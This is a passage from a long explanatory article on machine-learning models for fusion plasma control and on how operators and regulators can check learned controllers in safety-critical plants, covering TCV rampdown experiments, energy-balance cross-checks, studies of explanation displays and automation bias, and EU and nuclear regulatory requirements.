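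A similar equation tracks the particles, and standard formulas turn the results into f and other measures of stability. The important variables therefore have names and units. However, a network instead of a formula directly predicts the growth rate of the vertical instability, which is how quickly the plasma would drift up or down if nothing corrected it.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on 311 earlier rampdowns. Only five of these, all incomplete, came from the high-pressure, high-density regime that a reactor would need. The team then used 44 pulses at lower current to adjust only the confinement formulas. On 131 validation rampdowns, most forecasts of the main quantities were off by no more than tens of percent, but the worst 5 percent included large errors. Earlier models without such structure often needed thousands of pulses, though they also had broader tasks.

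The model can simulate about 10,000 rampdowns per second on one graphics processor. The researchers used reinforcement learning to search for schedules of current, beam heating and plasma shape that would quickly bring the plasma down to 40 kiloamperes and 0.5 kilojoules. They simulated each schedule under many random disturbances and penalised it when the chance of crossing a stability limit exceeded 5 percent. They programmed the chosen schedule into TCV's control system before the pulse, so the learned model did not control the plasma in real time.

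The original rampdown had disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes and 4 kilojoules. When the team tried the new schedules, it spent two pulses tracing an old software fault and lost vertical control of the plasma in the next. The schedule used in that pulse was acceptable at the intended gap between the plasma and the inner wall, but a small error in the gap raised the vertical growth rate about tenfold. After the team added gap errors to the simulations, a new schedule kept the plasma stable under similar errors.

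Five consecutive high-performance pulses then ended at low current and energy. The reduction in final energy compared with earlier pulses was statistically significant, but the reduction in final current was significant only when the researchers excluded the debugging pulses. They urge caution because the experiment had nine rampdowns in total, and conditions such as the state of the wall change between pulses.

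### A forecast made before the pulse

The last two pulses tested the model at a starting current of 170 kiloamperes, up from 140. The researchers had no rampdown data at that current in this high-performance regime. They designed the schedule and recorded the forecasts before running the experiment. Both pulses ended successfully. In one, most measurements fell within the predicted range, and the forecasts of energy and density were accurate. The other lost beam power and began its rampdown with an instability that the model did not include. Its measurements strayed further from the forecast, but the deviation was not large enough to cause a disruption.

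A prediction made before an experiment is stronger evidence than a fit made afterwards, because researchers who already have the result can change the equations, retune a parameter or find a reason to exclude an awkward pulse until the model matches. This test was also harder because the researchers had used the same model to choose the schedule, and such a search tends to favour schedules that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

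Even an increase of about 20 percent in current can make disruptions more common. At JET, a large European tokamak, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20 to about 50 percent, according to figures that Wang and colleagues cite.

The result rests on only two pulses, and it has other limits. Measurements are more likely to fall within a predicted range than to match a single predicted curve, especially when the range is wide. The researchers had also switched off the part of the model that predicts temperature and density at each point across the plasma. They computed those profiles after the pulses, so the profiles' reasonable agreement with measurements is weaker evidence. No network without the balance equations was tested in the same way, so the test cannot show how much the built-in physics contributed.

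### Combining a simulator with a network

In *Combining physics-based and data-driven predictions for quantitatively accurate models that extrapolate well*, Abbate, Fable and colleagues (2024) compared physical and learned models more directly, using recorded pulses. For one test, they trained a network on 13,572 DIII-D pulses with currents below 0.9 million amperes. They then forecast 300 milliseconds of plasma evolution in pulses with currents between 1.0 and 1.2 million amperes.

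Their physical simulator solves equations for the transport of heat and momentum. Its weak point is the rate χ at which turbulence spreads heat. In some versions, the researchers estimated the initial rate from measurements and used theory only for later changes:

χ(t) = χ measured at the start × (χ from theory at t / χ from theory at the start).

If the measured rate is 2 square metres per second and the theoretical rate rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the simulator scales the measured rate by the same ratio and uses 3. It can still get the right rate from a theory that is wrong by a constant factor, because the factor cancels, but not from one that gets the trend wrong.

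At the higher currents, a learned combination of the simulators and networks predicted better than either kind of model alone. This is plausible because their errors have different causes. The simulators conserve energy at any current but model turbulence only approximately, while the networks can learn effects that the simulators' theory misses, though only from conditions in their data.

The study does not show that this approach transfers to another machine. The researchers added 1,041 pulses from ASDEX Upgrade, a tokamak in Germany, to the DIII-D training data and found no significant improvement. The two machines differ in size, magnetic field and wall material, and their teams reconstruct some plasma quantities differently, so a network trained on both has to separate differences in the plasma from differences in data processing. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction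 in France, is an intended application, but the successful extrapolation was to higher current on DIII-D.

### A two-dimensional map of disruptions

Forecasting stored energy does not explain why a plasma disrupts. In *Plasma State Monitoring and Disruption Characterization using Multimodal VAEs*, Poels, Pau and colleagues (2025) compressed measurements from 1,629 TCV pulses into a map that people could inspect. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that represents each input as a small cloud of points in latent space and learns to reconstruct the input from that cloud. "Multimodal" in the title refers to multiple peaks in the distribution of latent points, not to multiple kinds of sensor.

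Every 5 milliseconds, the model turns 20 quantities, including the current, the Greenwald fraction and the strength of magnetic disturbances, into two latent numbers, so a pulse traces a path across a two-dimensional map. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, pushes the points into eight groups, and makes a second output separate disruptive regions from safe ones. The two axes have no physical names, but the decoder can compute the typical current, density or stability at any point on the map.

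After training, the researchers calibrated the risk at each place on the map against the fraction of the data there that came from pulses ending in disruption. The average error was about 3 percentage points on the data used to make the map and 7 on new pulses. The risk values apply only to the chosen data, in which 70 percent of pulses disrupted. If only 20 percent did, a region marked 50 percent would have a risk of roughly 10 percent, assuming that disruptive and non-disruptive pulses each looked the same as before. The risk measures how often pulses that visit a region eventually disrupt, not how soon.

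To compare the map with known causes, Poels and colleagues chose about 200 disrupted pulses from three kinds of experiment. The pulses began close together on the map and ended in different places:

| Experiment | Known problem | Where the pulses ended on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsals of ITER's standard plasma | Magnetic instabilities | Low safety factor, a measure of how the field lines twist |
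| Tests of the density limit | Too much density for the current | High Greenwald fraction |
| Plasmas with a reversed D-shaped cross-section | Vertical instability | High vertical growth rate |

The researchers also paired each disrupted pulse with a similar one that survived and looked for the measurements that differed most. These measurements again largely matched the known causes. The agreement is reassuring, but the model did not discover those causes independently. Its inputs included the Greenwald fraction and the vertical growth rate, so physicists had already done much of the variable selection.

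The map's separation of confinement modes is better evidence that it learned some structure on its own. Tokamak plasmas can switch from a low-confinement state (L-mode) to a high-confinement state (H-mode), which holds heat much better. Training used no labels for these modes, yet four of the eight groups contained almost only L-mode plasma and the other four contained mostly H-mode.

The map describes a plasma with only two numbers, so it leaves some information out. Poels and colleagues say that it mainly represents slow changes and misses much of the fast sequence just before a disruption. They suggest that a controller could follow a pulse on the map and move it towards a safer region, but they have not tested this. A nearby safe region shows what safe plasmas looked like in the data, but not which change of current or heating would take this plasma there, or whether that change would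 be safe.

### Reconstructing a slow diagnostic from fast ones

Thomson scattering may miss fast events altogether if they occur between its laser pulses. *Multimodal Super-Resolution* (Jalalvand, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents Diag2Diag, a network that estimates what the instrument would have measured during those gaps. On DIII-D, its inputs come from the interferometer, the microwave receivers, magnetic probes and two other diagnostics, and never include Thomson measurements.

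The researchers trained the network on the times when Thomson data existed, pairing each measurement with the latest readings from the other instruments. They also supplied the rates of change of the density and microwave signals. They then ran the network at times between Thomson measurements. In one example, the plasma's edge suddenly expelled heat and particles about 3,795 milliseconds into the pulse. Thomson measurements at 3,791 and 3,800 milliseconds missed this collapse, but the network's reconstruction showed it.

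Physicists call this kind of burst an edge-localised mode, or ELM. To check the reconstruction, Jalalvand and colleagues used a pulse with more than 20 nearly identical ELMs. Thomson scattering had measured different ELMs at different stages, so its combined measurements covered a complete cycle. The reconstruction of a single ELM closely followed this combined record, which is good evidence that the network is accurate for repeated ELMs of this kind.

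The larger claim concerns a method for suppressing ELMs in which external coils apply a small magnetic disturbance. Theory predicts that this disturbance will create *magnetic islands*, closed loops in the field that let heat and particles spread easily. This should flatten both temperature and density at the top and bottom of the steep region near the plasma's edge. Jalalvand and colleagues report that their reconstruction shows both quantities flattening in both places at once, which earlier measurements could not show. After the coils were turned off, the reconstructed profiles recovered within 10 milliseconds, much as a simulation had predicted, except for the density at the bottom.

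The theory was not part of the network's training, so the agreement is some evidence for the reconstruction. But a learned correlation could produce a similar result. If temperature and density nearly always fall together in the training data, the network might flatten both when an island flattened only the temperature. The interferometer gives some independent information about density, but only summed along a few lines, so it may not determine the change at one point near the edge. Averaging many reconstructed points would reduce their random errors but not an error they all share.

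A direct test would use real Thomson measurements that the network had never seen, taken at a high rate while the islands form and disappear. DIII-D's laser system could provide them, since it can fire up to 10,000 pulses per second for short periods. Researchers could also repeat the switch-off many times and combine the ordinary measurements, as they did for the bursts. Retraining the network without the interferometer would show whether the density reconstruction depends on the interferometer's density measurement or follows mainly from temperature.

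An accurate reconstruction could temporarily replace Thomson scattering after a failure, but it could not independently check the microwave temperature, because it is partly computed from that temperature.

### Models that combine many signals

Three recent models are each meant to serve many purposes. In *FusionMAE*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compress 88 diagnostic signals into a single latent state. They train the model to reconstruct randomly hidden signals from the rest. They want the latent state to serve as a common interface between a tokamak's sensors and its controls. In their conference summary, they claim improvements in control and simulation tasks, but they give no scores and do not say whether any of the control tasks involved a live plasma.

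*PanoMHD* (Noh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that needs fewer instruments. The model combines signals from two Mirnov coils with control settings, plasma shape and two measures of performance. The team chose the coils partly because the neutrons in a commercial reactor would rule out delicate instruments. A network converts the coil signals into a sequence of codes, and a transformer then predicts the codes and both performance measures 50 milliseconds ahead.

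On 101 new pulses from KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak, PanoMHD predicted the normalised plasma pressure with an R² of 0.987, compared with 0.957 for an earlier model that used Thomson scattering. However, pressure often changes little in 50 milliseconds, and the comparison does not include a forecast that it will stay the same. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the score reflects learned dynamics.

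PanoMHD also reached 97.3 percent accuracy in distinguishing L-mode from H-mode, against 94.5 percent for an earlier classifier. These figures are not directly comparable, because Noh and colleagues ran a separate classifier on the predicted coil signals and counted how often it gave the same answer as on the real signals. If that classifier gets the mode wrong on both, the result still counts as correct. They also compared some pulses with light from the plasma's edge, an independent sign of the mode, and the timing agreed well.

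In *TokaMind*, Boschi, Ordonez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) trained a foundation model on data from 11,573 pulses of MAST, a British tokamak. The data include magnetic measurements, temperature and density profiles, X-rays, actuator commands and maps of the magnetic field. The model can work with some signals missing. The table shows its average error on four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Best earlier network | TokaMind without pretraining | TokaMind with pretraining |
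|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the plasma's equilibrium | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Fast magnetic changes | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Temperature, density and other profiles | 0.343 | 0.273 | 0.278 |
| Magnetic instabilities | 0.326 | 0.353 | 0.301 |

Pretraining on many signals improved TokaMind's average results most on instability tasks. But the pretrained model did poorly at forecasting the frequency content of Mirnov coil signals, which can reveal an instability. Its error was 0.651, compared with 0.653 for predicting the average value. PanoMHD reports much more success with similar signals, but on another machine, with a different measure and forecasting task. Running both models on the same pulses would show whether the difference comes from the models.

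Boschi and colleagues also compared ways to compress the signals before they enter the model. A fixed cosine transform, whose output can be interpreted as frequencies, did slightly better than learned autoencoders. Using an interpretable input therefore did not reduce accuracy on these tasks, but the latent state that the transformer computes from it is still opaque.

Neither Noh and colleagues nor Boschi and colleagues report probing their model's latent state or changing a quantity inside it to see how the forecast responds. Both groups' results come from recorded data, not from controlling a plasma. Boschi and colleagues say TokaMind should not be used in safety-critical settings without validation on the particular machine, uncertainty estimates, tests with missing diagnostics, and human oversight.

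### What a reactor would still require

The strongest evidence from a live plasma supports building physics into the model and naming its important variables. At TCV, these choices let researchers plan with few relevant pulses and see which stability limit a schedule approached. The results give less support to strictly requiring readable equations throughout, because nobody has a complete equation for how the plasma loses heat. Wang and colleagues needed learned terms, but they limited how far some of these could depart from familiar formulas.

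Their experiment also suggests a compromise that supporters of readable control might accept. The learned model stayed outside the control loop, and the machine received a schedule that operators could inspect before the pulse. The schedules were fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues think a human expert with the same simulator might find similar ones. But a fixed schedule cannot respond when a heating beam fails. A reactor's control system would need to select from several prepared schedules or adjust one during the pulse, and adjusting one would bring the learned model back into the loop.

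The case for inspecting a freely trained model is weaker so far. Poels and colleagues' map is useful for studying past disruptions, but they trained it to be inspectable. The large multi-signal models could be inspected after training, but their published forecasts give little evidence of what inspection would find. Opaque controllers have acted on plasmas in earlier reinforcement-learning experiments, but those experiments don't establish that a guard could prevent every damaging disruption.

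A reactor would also need far more evidence of reliability. If five independent pulses under the same conditions all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take 299 successes in a row. Even the first calculation does not apply to the five good pulses at TCV, because the team changed the schedules between them. A new reactor cannot run hundreds of risky rampdowns at full power, so much of the evidence has to come from lower-power pulses, other machines and simulations.

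Predict-first tests are a practical way to collect evidence about a learned model. Before each increase in current, the operators could record the range they expect for energy, density and vertical growth rate, and the result that would make them stop. After each step, they could retrain the model and make a new forecast before the next increase. Retraining the TCV model and its schedules took less than ten hours on one processor, so operators could do it between days of operation. The tests would have to include failed heating beams, missing diagnostics and control errors, because a model that forecasts exactly when everything works may still be wrong about the pulses most likely to damage the machine.

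Some of the missing physics may not appear at lower power. Wang and colleagues write that future models need to include the build-up of impurities and certain magnetic instabilities. Transfer to a new machine is also unproven. Abbate and colleagues report that planners of STEP, a proposed British fusion plant, think no current model of temperature and density profiles is validated well enough to make predictions for a reactor. Until a model is, a rampdown model for a new plant needs a wide margin around its stability limits, and operators need a way to shut down the plasma that does not depend on the model being right.

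## Whether operators can check what the model says

Operators had time to look over the planned schedule before each rampdown test at TCV. People on shift in a control room usually have less time, which limits what they can check. An engineer who studies a controller between updates may have weeks, which is enough to fit probes, change variables inside the model and replay old faults. A shift supervisor deciding whether to leave the controller running has minutes, which is enough to compare it with several instruments and perhaps call a colleague. An operator facing an alarm has seconds, and can compare two numbers or switch to a backup. Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders are therefore tools for the engineer.

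*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), makes a similar distinction. If an AI system helps to design safety equipment, people can verify its output before anyone acts on it. If it controls or protects a reactor, they may be able to verify the output in principle but not in time. The regulators conclude that a system that controls or protects a reactor must work properly, or more robust equipment must limit the harm when it fails.

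### An energy balance in a cooling loop

Suppose that a learned controller manages a loop of cooling water and that one of its internal variables is the heat the equipment is producing. The variable currently stands at 9.5 megawatts. In steady operation the water carries away all the heat, so anyone with a flow meter and two thermometers can work out the same quantity. If ṁ is the mass flow, c the specific heat of water and ΔT the rise in temperature between inlet and outlet, then

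Q = ṁ c ΔT = 100 kg/s × 4.2 kJ/(kg·K) × 20 K = 8,400 kW = 8.4 MW.

The model's estimate is 1.1 megawatts higher, a gap of 13 percent. Whether that justifies an alarm depends on the accuracy of the instruments. If their errors are independent, the relative errors combine as

(σ_Q/Q)² = (σ_ṁ/ṁ)² + (σ_ΔT/ΔT)².

This calculation assumes a standard deviation of 2 percent for the flow meter and 0.5 K for each thermometer. The temperature rise is the difference between two readings, so its standard deviation is √2 × 0.5, or 0.71 K, which is 3.5 percent of the 20 K rise. Combining this with the flow meter's 2 percent gives a standard deviation of 4.1 percent, or 0.34 megawatts. The gap is 3.2 times that, and random errors would produce one that large only about once in 800 checks.

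But the model's estimate also has errors. The table shows how the same gap looks with better and worse thermometers, first for a model with no error and then for one whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 megawatts.

| Error of each thermometer (K) | Error of the measured heat (MW) | Gap in standard deviations, exact model | Gap in standard deviations, model error of 0.5 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
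| 0.1 | 0.18 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A gap between the model's temperature estimate and the thermometer readings means almost nothing if the thermometers are poor. Even if they are good, the gap is notable only when the model is normally accurate, so the engineers have to measure the model's usual error before they can set a threshold.

How often the check runs also matters. If it ran every second, with independent random errors each time, a false alarm rate of one in 800 would produce about a hundred false alarms a day. Averaging the readings over a minute removes most of this random error, but it doesn't correct for a badly calibrated thermometer, whose error stays the same all day.

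An alarm does not show whether the model or an instrument is wrong. The water would be removing 9.5 megawatts, rather than the measured 8.4, if the true flow were 113 kilograms per second or the true temperature rise were 22.6 K. A supervisor with a few minutes can check a second flow meter and the temperature of the equipment. If the equipment really is producing 9.5 megawatts while the water removes only 8.4, the remaining 1.1 megawatts must be heating the equipment. If the equipment stores as much heat per degree as 20 tonnes of water, it will warm by about 0.8 K a minute, which a thermometer on it should soon show.

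The joint regulators' paper says that reactor operators today trust their gauges partly because they can compare one channel with another or turn to an alternate instrument, which usually makes a fault easy to spot. An energy balance lets them check a learned model in a similar way. A computer can do the arithmetic, display both figures and raise the alarm.

To check the model against plant gauges, operators need a variable in megawatts, because no gauge measures an unnamed latent number. A probe could estimate that variable from the model's latent state, provided that the controller's valve commands depend on the information the probe reads. Features from a sparse autoencoder are too unstable for a permanent display.

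Like the guard over the wax pan, the check needs its own sensor. Suppose the flow meter has drifted and reads 100 when the true flow is 113. If the model takes that reading as an input, its estimate may fall to about 8.4 megawatts. The estimate then agrees with the check's figure, although both are 12 percent too low. A plant with only one flow meter has to choose between giving its readings to the model and keeping it for the check, so it needs a second, independent meter to do both.

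### Importance scores, confidence values and reasons in words

Developers of explainable AI usually propose other kinds of display, such as *feature importance*, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output, for example 45 percent for the outlet temperature and 30 percent for the pump current. This can help if the operator knows that the outlet thermometer is broken. Otherwise the operator has nothing to compare the percentages with, and the same percentages could accompany an estimate of 8.4 or 9.5 megawatts.

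A confidence value of 90 percent should mean the model is right in nine out of ten similar cases. It may help an operator decide when to be suspicious, but not which instrument to look at. It is also least dependable for a fault unlike anything in the data engineers used to calibrate it.

A written explanation can be more useful if it mentions something measurable. An operator who reads "The outlet is hot because the pump has slowed" can check the pump's speed gauge. But a language model can write an equally fluent explanation for a wrong estimate. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory reduce this risk by separating the diagnosis from the explanation. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, a diagnostic program called PRO-AID uses physics-based models to find faults, and generative AI only has to explain the result. The AI could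 still explain the diagnosis badly, but engineers can check the diagnosis without relying on the text.

In a study described by Digital Health Insights, giving physicians explanations written by a language model did not make them significantly more accurate than giving them the AI's prediction alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. That could be valuable in a control room, where an unsure operator can ask for help, though the result may not carry over from physicians to plant operators.

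### What people did with the explanations

Much of the controlled evidence comes from students. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 undergraduates to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. An automated aid recommended one and was right 75 percent of the time. For half of the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed which obstacles the aid took into account and how each changed the calculation. The students could compare these with a map. About half of them were also told whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

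The fuller display led to more accurate use of the advice, faster decisions and lower reported workload. The confidence labels had no overall effect, although students rejected more recommendations, both wrong and correct, when the label showed lower confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw an updated confidence display were less inclined to follow the automation blindly, but they often rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

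People can use advice more accurately without catching more of its errors. Suppose 75 of 100 recommendations are correct and 25 are wrong. A user who accepts 60 of the correct ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones makes 75 good decisions. If a better display leads the same user to accept 68 of the correct ones, the total rises to 83, but the user still misses ten errors, and the number of missed errors matters more for safety than the total. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their earlier studies, fuller displays helped mostly by getting users to accept more correct advice, and that another group found a fuller display made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

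In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the information on the screen independently of the recommendation. They gave 142 students a similar task with 120 missions, half with a recommendation and half without. One group received no extra information, another saw bar graphs of each vehicle's calculated scores, and a third saw both the graphs and the calculations behind them. The software sometimes missed an obstacle or miscalculated its effect, and the students with graphs had to judge on every mission whether the information was accurate.

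With recommendations, the students chose the better vehicle more often and decided faster, but they became worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people scrutinise the figures more when they aren't given a recommendation. The extra information sped up decisions and lowered workload, but it significantly improved choices only when combined with a recommendation. These results are a reason to show the cooling loop's 8.4 and 9.5 before any advice about the valve, but not a decisive one, because the students made worse choices overall without recommendations.

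A smaller experiment, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, had 30 people diagnose anomalies with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. They performed better when the agent explained its recommendations. They also trusted the agent more and were more confident in their own answers, which helps only when the agent is right. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review that covers 20 papers on explainability, reports that explanations increased trust and reliance in several studies but in others added to mental load, slowed people down or failed to improve trust.

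### Air traffic controllers and a heat map

Trained operators are harder to recruit. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experienced controllers, most of them now instructors, and 10 students close to finishing their training. In a simulator in Toulouse, a search algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft whose paths came too close. A plain display showed the proposed routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other was a heat map of the routes the algorithm had explored, with green for changes that kept the aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart and red for the rest.

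The researchers estimated mental workload from brain signals and found it slightly lower with the heat map. In questionnaires, participants also said they were more willing to use a tool with the heat map. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and the study measured 21 people in one scenario per display. The heat map did not significantly change how much participants thought the tool would improve their work.

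In interviews, the experts preferred the plain display. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information, and participants considered it more suitable for training and planning than for live traffic. These views are hard to reconcile with the questionnaire, and it would take a larger experiment to settle the question. Even the plain display gave the smallest distance between the aircraft in nautical miles, which controllers are there to protect and can judge from the radar picture. The experts' preference therefore gives more support to showing operators a result they can check than to showing them how the algorithm reached it.

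None of these measures shows whether a controller would have caught a bad route. A breast imaging study used a better design for testing this. Researchers secretly changed 30 percent of an AI's recommendations by one category, so that the errors looked plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* explains that each radiologist read images alone, with the AI's advice, and with advice plus heat maps, at least a month apart. Comparing the sessions could show how often wrong advice misled the radiologists and whether the heat maps made it more persuasive.

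Researchers could run the same kind of test in a simulated control room, though they would need enough trained people. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) studied four groups of 23 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant, each with a different level of support, up to an AI system that helped with decisions. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process. None of these experiments involved licensed reactor operators checking a learned model of their own plant. US nuclear plants use AI mainly to search documents, so few such operators can have practised this kind of checking.

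### When wrong advice is rare

The aid in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment was wrong in a quarter of the missions, so the students had good reason to stay alert. A controller acceptable for use in a plant should be wrong far less often. If it makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions, an operator may work for months without seeing one. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works, and then they are no longer an effective backup. The regulators also mention the opposite problem, in which operators second-guess every automatic decision.

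*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises experiments in which over-reliance grew with repeated use. It grew even when people worked in short sessions spread over a longer period, so fatigue was not the only cause. In two further studies, participants relied on recommendations sensibly when decisions were easy but became much more over-reliant when decisions were difficult. These were not control-room studies, but if operators behave the same way, they will depend most on the model during an unfamiliar emergency, when it is probably least reliable.

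Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers advise testing the algorithm and its users together, when the algorithm performs well, moderately and poorly. A plant could do this during routine simulator training. Instructors would set the model's estimate to 9.5 megawatts while the simulated equipment produced 8.4, and count the crews that noticed within five minutes. They would repeat the exercise with an importance display, a confidence value and a heat balance. Even if all 20 crews in a test noticed the error, the true share that would miss it could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

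### A screen for abnormal events

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a display for operators who must decide which abnormal operating procedure applies after an alarm. A yellow panel shows the most likely diagnosis, and operators can select it to see other candidates with confidence levels. The display also shows the variables behind the diagnosis, their trends, and whether the plant meets the written conditions for starting each procedure. It also indicates whether a sensor may be faulty and how long the plant has before an automatic shutdown, or trip.

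The last figure is useful to an operator who has only seconds to act. If a temperature is 10 degrees below its trip limit and rising by half a degree per second, it will reach the limit in about 20 seconds. Most of the supporting evidence consists of named variables and setpoints that the crew already knows. Cho and Lee put the details one or two steps below the first screen so that they don't get in the way.

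Cho and Lee's paper describes the design of the display but does not test it on operators. The student experiments suggest that such a test should check whether a single diagnosis in a prominent yellow panel helps a crew act faster but also makes them less likely to examine the evidence underneath. The sensor check deserves particular attention, because a diagnosis based on a faulty reading could look convincing at every level of the display.

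### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations, the circumstances in which it may create risks, and any features that help explain its output.

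Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. It also requires that the system's design help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Neither article requires a readable latent state. A heat balance could help a plant meet the duty to notice anomalies, even if most of the model remained opaque.

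These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

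The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules for aviation in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that the first proposal is a general framework meant to support systems that are "technically reliable and operationally understandable". A second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

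EASA, as quoted by Cartocci and colleagues, defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information with the appropriate level of detail" at the right time. Timing matters because a correct explanation that takes two minutes to read is useless to a controller with ten seconds. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person also needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover. The information should cover the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the situation. An opaque model could in principle meet that standard if its developers documented and tested it well.

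EASA has also proposed extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation in which the user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present, an explanation on a screen cannot prevent an accident, so protection has to come from earlier testing and automatic safeguards.

In a joint paper that is expressly neither a requirement nor guidance, the nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend the simplest suitable technology, which favours readable equations. They note that large, undivided AI models may be difficult to interrogate or diagnose, and that no method currently exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Their main response to opacity is to suggest that confidence may have to come from the surrounding system. For example, conventional equipment could limit the AI's outputs to a safe range, as a safety filter does. For operators,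 they suggest displays of uncertainty, alarms for questionable performance, and training in recognising failures and taking control.

A newer nuclear project comes closest to asking for something readable. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought regulators, operators and developers together to work through a hypothetical AI system that monitors a plant for anomalies. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, April 2026) covers the project's first report. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants wanted AI systems to "show their working" with justifications that people can quantify and audit. A named heat estimate with a known error would be one way to do this, but the project does not prescribe named variables or any other form of internal state.

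The participants also concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the safety stakes are high, and that independent layers of defence remain essential. They recommended developing standards for verifying and validating AI. Until such standards exist, developers have no agreed test for whether a readable latent state can serve as safety evidence.
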